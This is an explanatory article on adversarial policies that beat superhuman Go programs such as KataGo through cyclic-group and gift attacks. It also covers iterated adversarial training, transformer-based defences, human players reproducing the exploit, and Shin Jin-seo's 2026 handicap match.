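Search can correct the bad evaluation only if it reaches far enough ahead, because the value network keeps rating the ring as safe until the capture is close. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo with more visits in ten positions where it had made a losing move with 1,600. It found a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000.

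Those games came from an earlier version of the adversary that had trained against victims with at most 256 visits. When that version won, KataGo's last chance to save the game came on average 6.4 moves before the capture. When the final version beat KataGo playing with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The adversary had apparently learned to set traps that are harder for search to detect. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move when Wang and colleagues gave it a billion visits.

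After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was winning when KataGo played without search by luring it into forming large groups with few liberties, most of which weren't rings. This almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. The ring attack took over at around 270 million steps, but it didn't win consistently against search until close to 500 million.

### Beginners beat the adversaries

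One of the researchers, a novice at Go, played each adversary once with each colour and won all four games, beating the cyclic-group adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Wang and colleagues also let the public play this adversary on the KGS Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, the level of a fairly new player.

The adversary had a handicap in these games because its search used KataGo's policy network to predict its human opponents' moves, and many of those predictions must have been wrong. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of the human players would have helped much, because their attacks often fail even against other KataGo checkpoints.

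These losses complete a non-transitive cycle: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the human, and the human beats the adversary. When the human is a novice, the cycle doesn't depend on Elo estimates, since nobody doubts that KataGo can beat a novice.

### Older and newer checkpoints

KataGo's developers have published checkpoints from throughout its training, so Wang and colleagues could test their adversaries on older versions. If results were transitive, an adversary that beats the latest network would also beat the older, weaker ones.

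The pass attack shows that this can fail. For much of its training, the pass-attack adversary won more than 90% of its games against both KataGo's latest network and checkpoint 127, an earlier network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. As the adversary specialised further against the latest network, its win rate against checkpoint 127 fell to about 22%. The result is another cycle, this time without any humans, in which the adversary beats the latest network, the latest network is stronger than checkpoint 127, and checkpoint 127 beats the adversary. The adversary is like the joker, which beats 10 but loses to the numbers below it.

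The cyclic-group attack works on the latest network and on checkpoint 127, but not on checkpoint 39, which is much earlier and weaker. Early in its training, the adversary learned an attack against checkpoint 39 that didn't work well on the two later networks.

The analysis of the adversary's training games offers a possible reason why a weaker program would be safer. When checkpoint 39 is far ahead, it often makes unnecessary defensive moves, much as human beginners do. It probably doesn't detect the trap, but some of these moves happen to save the group under attack. A stronger player would usually treat such moves as a waste and play where it can gain more points, which gives the adversary time to finish its attack.

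Other tests suggest that training did remove some weaknesses. Wang and colleagues wrote two simple opponents that place stones at random, one anywhere on the board and the other as close to the edge as possible. Without search, Checkpoint 127 lost every game to both. The latest network did better, but still lost 45% of its games as Black to the opponent that played near the edge. Searching with four visits per move made both networks much harder for these opponents to beat.

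The later network was harder to beat with crude tricks, but it had weaknesses of its own that a trained adversary could find. These comparisons cover only a few checkpoints from one training run, so they can't establish how exploitability changes with skill in general. They show that an exploit that works against a strong program may fail against a weaker one.

### More search for the victim

More search makes KataGo stronger, and it also makes the cyclic-group attack less effective. Increasing KataGo's search from one visit to ten million lowers the adversary's win rate from 100% to 72%. KataGo may become more robust with more search, but there are other possible reasons for the drop. The adversary's model of KataGo becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more, and KataGo may also form fewer cyclic groups.

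The tests on single positions suggest that search improves KataGo's judgement of rings, but the adversary's poor model of KataGo's search matters too. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and in five of those it made a mistake in a winning position. When Wang and colleagues had it simulate KataGo's search in these five positions, it found the right move in all of them. In two cases, simulating ten visits was enough. If it had won those five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%.

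Against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and searching beyond 600 brought no benefit. This fits the idea that it wins through a learned trick rather than by looking further ahead than KataGo.

For the games at ten million visits, Wang and colleagues ran KataGo's search on 1,024 parallel threads to finish in a reasonable time. With the number of visits fixed, more threads tend to make the program weaker, so KataGo might have done somewhat better with a slower search on fewer threads.

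### Other Go programs

Wang and colleagues also played the cyclic-group adversary against two other programs without training it further. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so their moves often differed from its predictions.

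The adversary lost more than 90% of these games, but a 17-kyu player would normally never beat Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo. Its wins suggest that the two programs share some of KataGo's weakness, and people who learned the attack from the adversary's games have since beaten both. The matches don't add new non-transitive cycles, because the adversary lost most of them, and they don't show how vulnerable either program would be to an adversary trained against it.

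Like KataGo, both programs learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero, so the shared weakness could come from their training method, their type of network or something about Go itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and recommend trying the attack in other games.

### What the attack required

Training the cyclic-group adversary took about 2,223 V100 GPU-days, or 14% of the estimate for training KataGo. That estimate is a minimum, so the true share may be lower.

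Most of the compute used to train the adversary went to KataGo's searches late in the curriculum. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of the number in KataGo's own training. A version trained with 4.7% of the compute used to train KataGo won 65% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits, and one trained with 7.6% won 94%. The second half of the training therefore added little at that setting and mainly prepared the adversary for victims that searched more.

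KataGo looks less vulnerable if we consider how hard an exploit is to learn, as Timbers and colleagues suggest, as well as how exploitable the program is. KataGo had been in public use for several years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. They found it only after they had blocked an easier one and used far more computation than most users could afford. Still, that was only 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, which is small for an opponent that plays like a beginner and reliably beats a superhuman program.

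The attack also required a copy of KataGo's network to train against, and that network had to stay fixed. A fixed network is realistic, since most people use a downloaded network without changing it. But a person who lost to the same trick several times would start to avoid it, and KataGo's developers could retrain the program on the positions it had misplayed.

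## Experiments that tried to make Go programs robust

KataGo's developers began this retraining in December 2022. In about 0.08% of self-play games, the two copies of KataGo started from a hand-written position with a cyclic group already on the board. They played on from there, so the network learned the outcome of shapes that its own games almost never produce. The developers added more positions as online players found new versions of the attack, and the share of games starting from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

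The change eventually stopped the original adversary from winning, but KataGo trained for several hundred million more steps before the adversary's win rate dropped sharply. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against KataGo's network from May 2023. After about 1,155 more V100 GPU-days, the adversary won 47% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks from the same training run and tried two defences of their own. They trained their adversaries with Wang and colleagues' method and again gave them 600 visits per move.

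### What would count as robust

Tseng and colleagues judged Go programs by standards less strict than being unbeatable. The first is that a program shouldn't lose games that a person of ordinary skill could have saved by taking over for a few moves. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, so the person doesn't have to foresee the danger but must find the right moves without hindsight. Every defended program in the study failed this test. An amateur could usually stop a cyclic-group attack by capturing the adversary's stones inside the ring.

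Another standard for robustness is the amount of computation needed to train a winning adversary. A copy of the program wins half its games against the original, so an attacker can always reach a 50% win rate by using as much computation as the developers did. An exploit counts as low-compute if it takes far less than that.

The last standard is how much extra search helps a program beat a weak adversary. As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues measured how many more visits a program needs to beat a copy of itself that has a fixed number of visits. If the program needs far more visits than this to beat the adversary, search is not correcting the underlying mistake. None of the defended programs did well by this standard against its strongest adversary.

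### More hand-made positions

New adversaries still beat the KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received about 3.3 and 4.7 times as much training with cyclic-group positions as the May 2023 network.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the fix | Original cyclic-group attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
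| May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic-group attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic-group attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic-group attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic-group attack with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic-group attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The last column counts all of an adversary's training, including training inherited from earlier adversaries. The original attack's share is 10% here rather than 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. They estimate that the two latest networks play above the level of the best human even with 64 visits, so these adversaries beat those networks at clearly superhuman settings.

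The cyclic-group adversary for the December 2023 network built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's extra training left fewer working versions of the attack, which forced the adversary to specialise.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this adversary and from the gift attack to the training data. By May, the cyclic-group adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. The repair also took effect faster than the one that began in December 2022.

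Tseng and colleagues then spent another 293 GPU-days fine-tuning the adversary that Wang and colleagues had trained against the May 2023 network. The resulting attack used a bigger, oblong ring and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. They stopped the run while the win rate was still rising, because games against a deeply searching KataGo took too much compute.

This adversary also won games against older networks. It won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits without having trained against it. The earlier adversary, which had trained against the December network for 1,098 GPU-days of fine-tuning, won only 27%. So the December network already had the weakness to larger rings, but the earlier adversary had not found it. An adversary's win rate therefore depends on which attack it finds during training.

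The defence nearly eliminated each known attack with little loss of KataGo's ordinary strength. The new attacks also work less well against deep search than the original, which won 72% of its games even at ten million visits. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary of the work, adds that attacks on the defended programs took more training compute. The adversary for the May 2024 network had used 3,671 GPU-days in total, compared with 2,223 for the original. But KataGo's own training compute had nearly doubled in the meantime, so the attack's compute relative to KataGo's barely changed.

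### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack, which doesn't use cyclic groups, by starting training from an early checkpoint of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic-group attack. They hoped this would lead to a different attack.

The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly adds a second stone to a lone stone, and the adversary then captures both by placing one stone. KataGo now needs to capture that stone, but doing so would return the board to its position before KataGo added the second stone. The superko rule in these games forbids that repetition, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

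Another version of the rule, situational superko, bans a repeated position only if the same player is to move. It would allow the recapture, because the turn has passed from KataGo to the adversary. KataGo trains under several sets of rules, so it may be overgeneralising from those that allow the recapture.

There are reasons to doubt this explanation. KataGo's network receives the rules as an input, and another input marks moves that superko currently forbids. That second input is probably little help here, since the recapture becomes illegal only after the gift and the capture. A more serious problem is that, according to Tseng and colleagues, the exchange wouldn't benefit KataGo even without superko. Overgeneralisation might explain why KataGo evaluates the gift as harmless, but not why it gives away two stones. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes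 the gift as inexplicable. The explanation remains a conjecture, though playing the same positions under situational superko would test part of it.

Search protects KataGo better against the gift attack than against cyclic-group attacks, because the punishment always comes within a few moves of the gift, whereas a cyclic group can be doomed long before its capture. The gift adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo has more than 1,024 visits. The adversary also won no games against the June 2022 network, even when that network had only four visits. Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge the positions the adversary produces, so it had probably specialised in luring one network into a mistake that many of them would make.

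### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Since KataGo could learn to defend against any particular attack, Tseng and colleagues tried repeating the process. They started with the June 2022 network and the original adversary. In each of nine rounds, they fine-tuned the victim until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then fine-tuned the adversary against the new victim.

During its part of each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. Cyclic groups made up a far larger share of this training than of KataGo's official training. The victims quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest adversary when they had 256 visits, but they rarely reached 100%, and they kept losing when they had very little search.

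All the adversaries used cyclic groups, but the group inside the ring changed. In round 2 it was very large. In rounds 4 to 6 it was small, and the adversary first claimed the surrounding territory and then let the victim invade it, which closed the ring. The adversaries of rounds 7 and 8 built ko fights into the inside group, and the last one settled on a small diamond of stones. The victims had to learn each version separately, although a person who understood one would almost certainly know how to stop the others.

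Training the nine victims took 282 GPU-days, while training the nine adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In round 4, the victim needed only 8 GPU-days and the adversary 1,195. Training against a known attack thus took far less computation than finding one, but defenders have to do both. Several adversaries in the later rounds got stuck at low win rates, and Tseng and colleagues ran out of computation after round 9.

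They then tested the final victim against the last adversary, which no victim had trained against, and against two new adversaries that had never played the intermediate victims.

| Opponent of the final victim | Victim's visits | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's training compute, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended KataGo, also with 4,096 visits | 4,096 | 66% | 77% |
| Last adversary of the nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
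| Last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| First fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| First fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Second fresh adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Second fresh adversary | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

(The victim's share includes the adversaries it trained against, since it couldn't have learned its defence without them.)

The first fresh adversary started from the same early checkpoint as the gift adversary and found an elaborate version of the cyclic-group attack. The adversary lets the victim build "bamboo joints", which are two pairs of stones with two empty points between them. These connections are normally strong because if the opponent plays on one of the empty points, the owner plays on the other. In a game annotated on *Iterated adversarial training*, another page of the project's website, the first joint appears at move 24 and a large ring has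 formed by move 102. The adversary finally threatens to cut a joint, the victim connects as usual, and the connecting stone fills one of the ring's last liberties. The adversary then captures the ring. The victim could have saved it by capturing any of several exposed adversary stones.

At 4,096 visits, the original adversary's results show that undefended KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.94. The last adversary wins 59% of its games against the final victim, which gives a lower bound of only 0.18 on the final victim's exploitability. Undefended KataGo wins 66% simply by playing good Go, which raises the bound to 0.32. At 65,536 visits, the last adversary loses more games than it wins, so its results give no useful bound.

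By this measure, the nine rounds removed most of the known exploitability at high visits and lowered ordinary strength by about 107 Elo points. But these figures are lower bounds on exploitability, and they depend on how hard people have tried to find attacks. The last adversary's 59% win rate shows that a working attack existed, even though the two fresh adversaries nearly always lost at 4,096 visits and had stopped improving. The original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found an attack that worked against deep search. An opponent that plays like a beginner should win almost no games against a program this strong, let alone 42%.

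### A ladder that a new opponent broke

In games within the nine rounds, both sides appeared to improve steadily without getting worse against earlier opponents. With at least 16 visits, each victim typically beat every earlier adversary. The adversaries generally beat all the earlier victims, although the adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the victims they had trained against.

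The victims' training data still contained the games from all earlier rounds, which helped them much as an archive of old opponents would. Each adversary trained for so long that new games replaced the old ones in its data, yet the adversaries still beat the earlier victims. Each victim was a lightly retrained copy of the one before, so a weakness in the latest victim had probably been present in the earlier ones too.

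Yet the first fresh adversary won 81% of its games against the final victim at 512 visits, after less than 5% as much training. It was winning more than 60% at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat undefended KataGo at that setting. In the joker game, ten checkpoints ranked in a perfect order because none of them played the joker. Similarly, the victims here had trained against nine adversaries, all from one lineage, and a tenth with a different history still beat the final victim.

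The ladder also holds only between victims and adversaries. The defended victims are slightly weaker at ordinary Go than the network they started from. This produces another non-transitive cycle, in which undefended KataGo beats the final victim, the final victim beats the original adversary, and the original adversary beats undefended KataGo. Two of the three are superhuman at 4,096 visits.

Training against a growing set of opponents made the victim robust to that set and to some similar opponents, but not to all possible attacks, even within the single family of cyclic-group attacks. To cover them all, the search for adversaries would have to use much less compute or be much more varied. Tseng and colleagues also suggest methods that train whole populations of agents, such as PSRO.

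### Replacing the convolutional network

KataGo and the other programs that had lost to cyclic-group attacks probably all used convolutional neural networks. In each layer of such a network, the values at a point on the board depend only on those at nearby points, so information takes many layers to cross the board. Wu had suggested that this leads the network to learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large rings. (KataGo isn't purely local. In an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he explains that he added ways to combine information from the whole board within one layer.)

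Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can combine information from across the whole board in a single layer. It learned only from self-play, so it couldn't have copied the weakness from a convolutional program. Training took 563 GPU-days, a small fraction of KataGo's total. Its estimated rating was 3863 at 32,768 visits, just below the highest human rating on record at the time, and 3974 at 65,536 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

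The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. After 409 GPU-days of fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. This shows that a program without convolutions can have the same weakness. The adversary had used more than four times as much computation as its victim in total, so the result doesn't show that the transformer could be exploited from scratch with little computation. The fine-tuned adversary also beat a small convolutional program that Tseng and colleagues had trained for comparison, so it wasn't relying on a quirk of transformers.

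The transformer remained highly vulnerable on 13×13 boards, though it should have done better on small boards if the problem was that 16 layers were too few to follow a large ring. On an 11×11 board, Tseng and colleagues built a position with a ring that Black was winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning with 512 visits. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, White's estimated chance fell to 1.7%. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the mistake.

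They also tracked the transformer and the convolutional program during training, and both became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they got stronger. One would expect the opposite if stronger play were generally harder to exploit. However, the original adversary had learned to beat a very strong network, so it may fail against weak ones for the same reason it failed against KataGo's checkpoint 39. Only adversaries trained separately against each checkpoint could show whether exploitability itself rises with skill.

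The architecture may still affect how severe the problem is. At a given strength, the transformer was somewhat less vulnerable to the original adversary than the convolutional program. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary convolutional network with a hybrid that includes transformer layers. Each network played against the original adversary from 24 positions with rings, taken from that adversary's games, 30 times per position. The convolutional network lost about 70% of these games, and the hybrid about 24%.

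That is a large improvement, but the test was much easier than facing a new adversary, because this one had trained against KataGo and had no chance to adapt to either network. Training KataGo on hand-made positions had already reduced the same adversary's win rate to about zero, but fine-tuning the adversary raised it again.

### Rare positions or self-play itself

Wu also argued that cyclic groups are too rare for the network to learn about them. In a 2023 comment on the post *Go has been un-solved*, he wrote that a notable case comes up in top professional play only once every few years. A simple count of liberties that ignores rings would be right in more than 99.9% of cases, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn anything better. He was more than 70% confident that convolutions and scarce data together were the main reason for the weakness.

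In the interview with Go Magic, Wu gives another example of a rule that works until a group closes into a ring. Players call the empty points that keep a group alive its eyes, and judge whether an eye is real partly by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds at least two of those points, the eye is usually false and gives no protection. But in a shape called the two-headed dragon, a group loops around and joins itself, so two eyes that look false are enough to keep it alive. This shape fools people too at first, but they usually understand it once somebody explains it.

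KataGo's fix supports this account, because adding examples corrected the vast majority of the positions that the network used to misjudge. Wu still considers the problem unsolved. No set of examples can include every possible fight around a ring, because the outcome depends on how many liberties each group has, which ones they share, the size of their eyes and whether there are kos, and sometimes three or four groups are involved at once.

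Over nine rounds of training, the victims played nearly a fifth of their new games against adversaries that specialised in cyclic groups, yet they still lost to rings with a different inside shape. That training should have given them enough examples of rings, so a lack of examples is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It seems more likely that the network learns a separate correction for each kind of ring and never forms the general concept that an amateur would, so there are always unfamiliar kinds that can beat it.

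With convolutions ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that plays only copies of itself is under little pressure to explore, and it may settle on a way of judging groups that works only in its own games. For example, the transformer lost a game against a professional after misplaying the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence. Early versions of KataGo also misplayed it, until the developers added positions from the sequence to its training. KataGo now starts 14% of its self-play games from custom positions like these, which the transformer's training did not include.

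But self-play can't be the whole explanation either. The two networks that Ju and colleagues compared learned from a million online games between strong human players, without any self-play, and the convolutional one still usually lost from positions with rings. That fits the rarity account better, because human games contain very few cyclic groups too. However, both networks were probably much weaker than KataGo, so they might have lost these difficult positions for many other reasons.

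The two explanations overlap, because self-play is one way to produce data in which rings are rare. Imitating human games is another. A training method that searched for opponents that could beat the current program would produce different data. Separating the two explanations would require training a superhuman Go program that way and then attacking it with new adversaries.

### KataGo since May 2024

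KataGo has changed a good deal since these experiments. In May 2024, its developers released the first of a series of larger networks, which they expected to be by far the strongest yet for a given number of visits. Tseng and colleagues did not attack this series because they would have had to adapt their software first.

In the summer of 2026, KataGo released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, claims in its announcement *Transformers are here* that these networks give significantly stronger analysis at nearly the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. If so, KataGo's developers have found a better way to use transformers in Go than Tseng and colleagues, whose version was weaker than a convolutional network when given the same amount of computation.

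There appears to be no published attack on any KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which discusses attacks on game-playing agents, cites only Wang and colleagues' original attack on KataGo. This is only weak evidence that the newer networks are robust, since there is no sign that anyone has trained an adversary against them. They are stronger and may have learned from many more cyclic-group positions, so the old adversaries would probably do badly against them. However, training on such positions and switching to a transformer each failed against adversaries that could adapt, and it would be surprising if combining them were enough.

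## Humans against deployed Go programs

Wang and colleagues' adversary took thousands of GPU-days to train and queried KataGo's network before every move. A person can carry out the same attack without that computation or access to the network. Kellin Pelrine, a member of their team, learned it from records of the adversary's games and then used it against released programs without computer help during the games. The American Go Association, relaying a *Financial Times* report, places him one level below the top amateur ranking.

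### Pelrine's games

Pelrine played most of his reported games on the public server KGS against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that was the strongest bot available there at the time. Its operator had no connection to the researchers. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. A player facing an equal opponent would do that well about once in 2,000 tries, and no amateur is close to KataGo's strength in ordinary play. If he took each colour about equally often, the bot's estimated exploitability is at least about (14 − 1)/15 ≈ 0.87, although 15 games leave a wide margin of error.

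He also won when he gave the bot three, five and nine handicap stones, although nine stones is normally an overwhelming head start. He then beat KataGo and Leela Zero running at 100,000 visits per move, settings at which even top professionals normally lose.

Wang and colleagues annotate four of these games, in which Pelrine set the same trap as the adversary. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

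| Opponent | Inner group in place | Ring surrounded | Program resigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | move 36 | move 122 | move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | move 61 | move 156 | move 199 |
| JBXKata005, no handicap | move 41 | move 133 | move 237 |
| JBXKata005, with nine extra stones | move 38 | move 141 | move 227 |

The programs had plenty of time to react. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement still had many defects at move 141, and the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured some of the stones around it. Against Leela Zero, he passed up a safe connection at move 95 and started surrounding the ring instead.

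The adversary rarely beat Leela Zero, whose replies it often mispredicted. Pelrine beat it without needing to predict its exact moves. This suggests the programs share a tendency to misjudge rings of stones, which a person who understands it can exploit in many positions.

Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. Tencent hasn't released FineArt for download, so the attack can transfer to a program that outsiders can't train against. Wang and colleagues list these reproductions but don't say how many games the players needed or how much search the programs used.

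Ordinary games on KGS reproduced the rest of the non-transitive cycle. Other bots there lost to the adversary's attack, and novices beat the adversary. The older pass-attack adversary is even easier for a person to beat. According to *Human games*, a collection of records from FAR AI, the research organisation behind the project, the team's novice beat it by 253.5 and 314.5 points on a 361-point board.

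The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the attack as simple enough for an amateur. Pelrine is close to the top of the amateur scale, so his games don't show that a beginner could do the same.

Pelrine beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat Pelrine. Pelrine, the weakest player in this cycle, is much stronger than the adversary, which plays like a beginner against everyone except the programs it fools. He can play normal Go against people and use the attack only against programs, so a single strategy can play at a strong amateur level and also beat KataGo.

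### AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol

DeepMind had met a possible weakness of this kind years earlier. In March 2016, the South Korean professional Lee Sedol played five games against AlphaGo without a handicap and won only the fourth. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said in a statement about that game, printed by the startup news site beSUCCESS, that because AlphaGo improved through self-play, it was "hard to say when and where holes in its knowledge will occur". He thought a strong player might be able to push it into one, and he credited Lee with finding a sequence in the centre that caused it great difficulty. He added that such weaknesses are hard to find through internal evaluations alone.

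But Lee's win is weak evidence that AlphaGo had such a hole. A player about 240 Elo points weaker is expected to win one game in five without any trick. Lee also lost the fifth game, so he didn't show that he could repeat the win. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders couldn't check whether it would misplay similar positions again.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

For the tenth anniversary of Lee's match, the Korea Baduk Association organised three games in July 2026 between KataGo and Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin received two handicap stones, worth about 18.5 points, and started each game with an estimated 99% chance of winning. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose two stones because he thought humans couldn't win an even game and three stones would make him the favourite.

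Most experts were less optimistic. According to The Korea Times, many said a single win would count as a success, and some analysts thought Shin might need as many as six stones. Shin won the match 2–1, although International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he had never beaten a program of similar strength with two stones in practice.

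| Game | Date | Result | Moves | Points Shin lost relative to his 18.5-point start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | Shin resigned, an estimated 28.8 points behind | 245 | 47.3 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 | 14 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 | 7 |

The last column measures how much better KataGo played, but only roughly, because a player who is ahead will often give up a point or two to make the win safer. In game 2, Shin lost about a tenth of a point per move relative to KataGo, and in game 3 even less.

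Shin and KataGo played under different conditions. Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* reports that Shin had five hours per game plus a 30-second countdown, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. KataGo ran on four consumer RTX 3090 graphics cards. It also had to stop computing while Shin was thinking, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

Still, this was a very strong version of KataGo. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that it could examine 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If these are visits, that is about six times the search at which Wang and colleagues rated a much older KataGo network far above the best human.

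Shin planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. The plan failed in game 1, where KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to one of his corner stones. Shin thought the move lost KataGo about a point, but he said it made a month of preparation useless. At move 103 he tried to split KataGo's groups, and the estimated winning chances turned against him for the first time. KataGo then captured five of his stones in the lower right.

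In game 2, he steered into a long corner sequence that professionals have studied since AlphaGo made it popular. After 53 moves it had settled about a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room for complications. He then broke with his plan at move 102 by cutting a large group of KataGo's stones in two, after checking that he had enough time left to read out the fight.

Game 3 was the quietest. Shin built a large territory from the top of the board into the centre and accepted small losses in the upper right to keep the position simple. The Korea Times reported that his estimated winning chances were 95% or higher throughout.

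None of this looks like the cyclic-group attack, and the accounts in The Korea Times, Korea JoongAng Daily, Segye Ilbo and Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨* don't mention cyclic groups. Shin tried to surround KataGo's central group in game 1, but that was an ordinary attack, and it backfired. His general approach was close to the opposite of Pelrine's, which depends on one huge capture.

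Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone handicap, and that his result didn't compare with Lee's win in an even game. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, he also doubted that his defensive style would work without a handicap, where he would have to return to fighting and create complications.

He also thought that KataGo's weakness was being "too perfect", because it takes no desperate risks even when it is behind. That fits with how ordinary search works, since it rejects a trap that has a simple defence even when a tired human might miss that defence. A version of KataGo that modelled Shin's likely replies, as the adversary modelled KataGo's, might have done better against him.

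### Two handicap results

Go players have long used handicap stones to measure differences in skill. Shin's match suggests KataGo is roughly two stones stronger than the best human, but Pelrine's win suggests it is at least nine stones weaker than a strong amateur. No single scale of skill is consistent with both results, since Shin is much stronger than Pelrine.

Pelrine played programs from 2023 or earlier. KataGo had since gained new networks and trained on many positions with rings, so his attack might have failed against the 2026 version. But the conflict remains, because the older KataGo was already superhuman by Wang and colleagues' estimates when it lost to the attack.

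The results conflict because they measure different things. Shin adapted to KataGo by studying it for months and giving up his usual style, but he still tried to play good moves and lose as few points as possible, so his score mostly reflects the gap in ordinary play. Pelrine's score reflects how badly KataGo handles one kind of position that he could deliberately create.

Shin's wins don't show that KataGo is exploitable. White almost certainly loses under perfect play when it starts 18.5 points behind, so KataGo's two losses were no worse than the result expected from perfect play. The clearest failure in the match was Shin's loss in game 1, which he started from a winning position. In the nine-stone game, by contrast, KataGo lost despite starting with an advantage that should have been overwhelming.

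Shin's three-game match is too short to estimate his win rate well. If his true chance of winning with two stones were only 25%, he would still win at least two games out of three about 16% of the time. Pelrine's nine-stone win was a single game, but it is strong evidence that the program has a serious weakness, because such a win would almost never happen otherwise. One game is not enough to estimate how often the attack works at that handicap or how many other players could carry it out. For ordinary games, the 14 wins out of 15 are much better evidence, but they came from one expert who knew exactly what to look for, playing against one bot.

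Shin's match may also help explain why professionals used KataGo for years without finding the weakness. According to Yangcheng Evening News, when a program that people know to be stronger leaves an unsettled group undefended, they assume it has already worked out a reply and avoid the fight. This caution is usually sensible, and it helped Shin protect his lead. But the cyclic-group attack works because KataGo sometimes leaves a group undefended when it is in danger. Players who trust the program have little reason to test whether such a group can survive.

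## Exploitability of self-play agents in other games

Wang and colleagues left open whether Go programs are unusually easy to exploit. Results from other games can help answer this, but exploitability gets harder to measure as games get larger. In small games, a computer can calculate the best response to an agent exactly. In medium-sized games, researchers train an opponent to exploit the agent, which gives a lower bound on its exploitability. For the largest games, researchers mostly have match results, which measure strength rather than exploitability.

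### Small games with exact answers

In many of the small test games, the players move at the same time or hide information from each other. Optimal play then usually requires some randomness, and plain self-play tends to cycle as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Many recent methods keep self-play but add regularisation, a penalty that pulls the policy towards randomness or a reference policy.

Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much regularisation one such method needs. At each step, a player's new probability of choosing action a is proportional to

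exp((Q(a) + β log π(a)) / (α + β))

where Q(a) is the action's expected result against the opponent's current policy and π(a) is its current probability. A larger α makes the policy more random, and a larger β makes it change more slowly. Ota and colleagues prove that two players who use this rule and start close enough to its fixed point will converge to it if

α(α + 2β) > ‖R‖²/4

where ‖R‖ is a measure of the size of the payoffs. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Here ‖R‖ = 2, so α(α + 2β) has to be greater than 1. With α = 0.5 and β = 1 it is 1.25, and the players converged. With α = 0.3 and β = 1 it is 0.69, and they cycled. If α is 0, the left side is 0 however large β is, so changing the policy slowly is not enough without some pull towards randomness.

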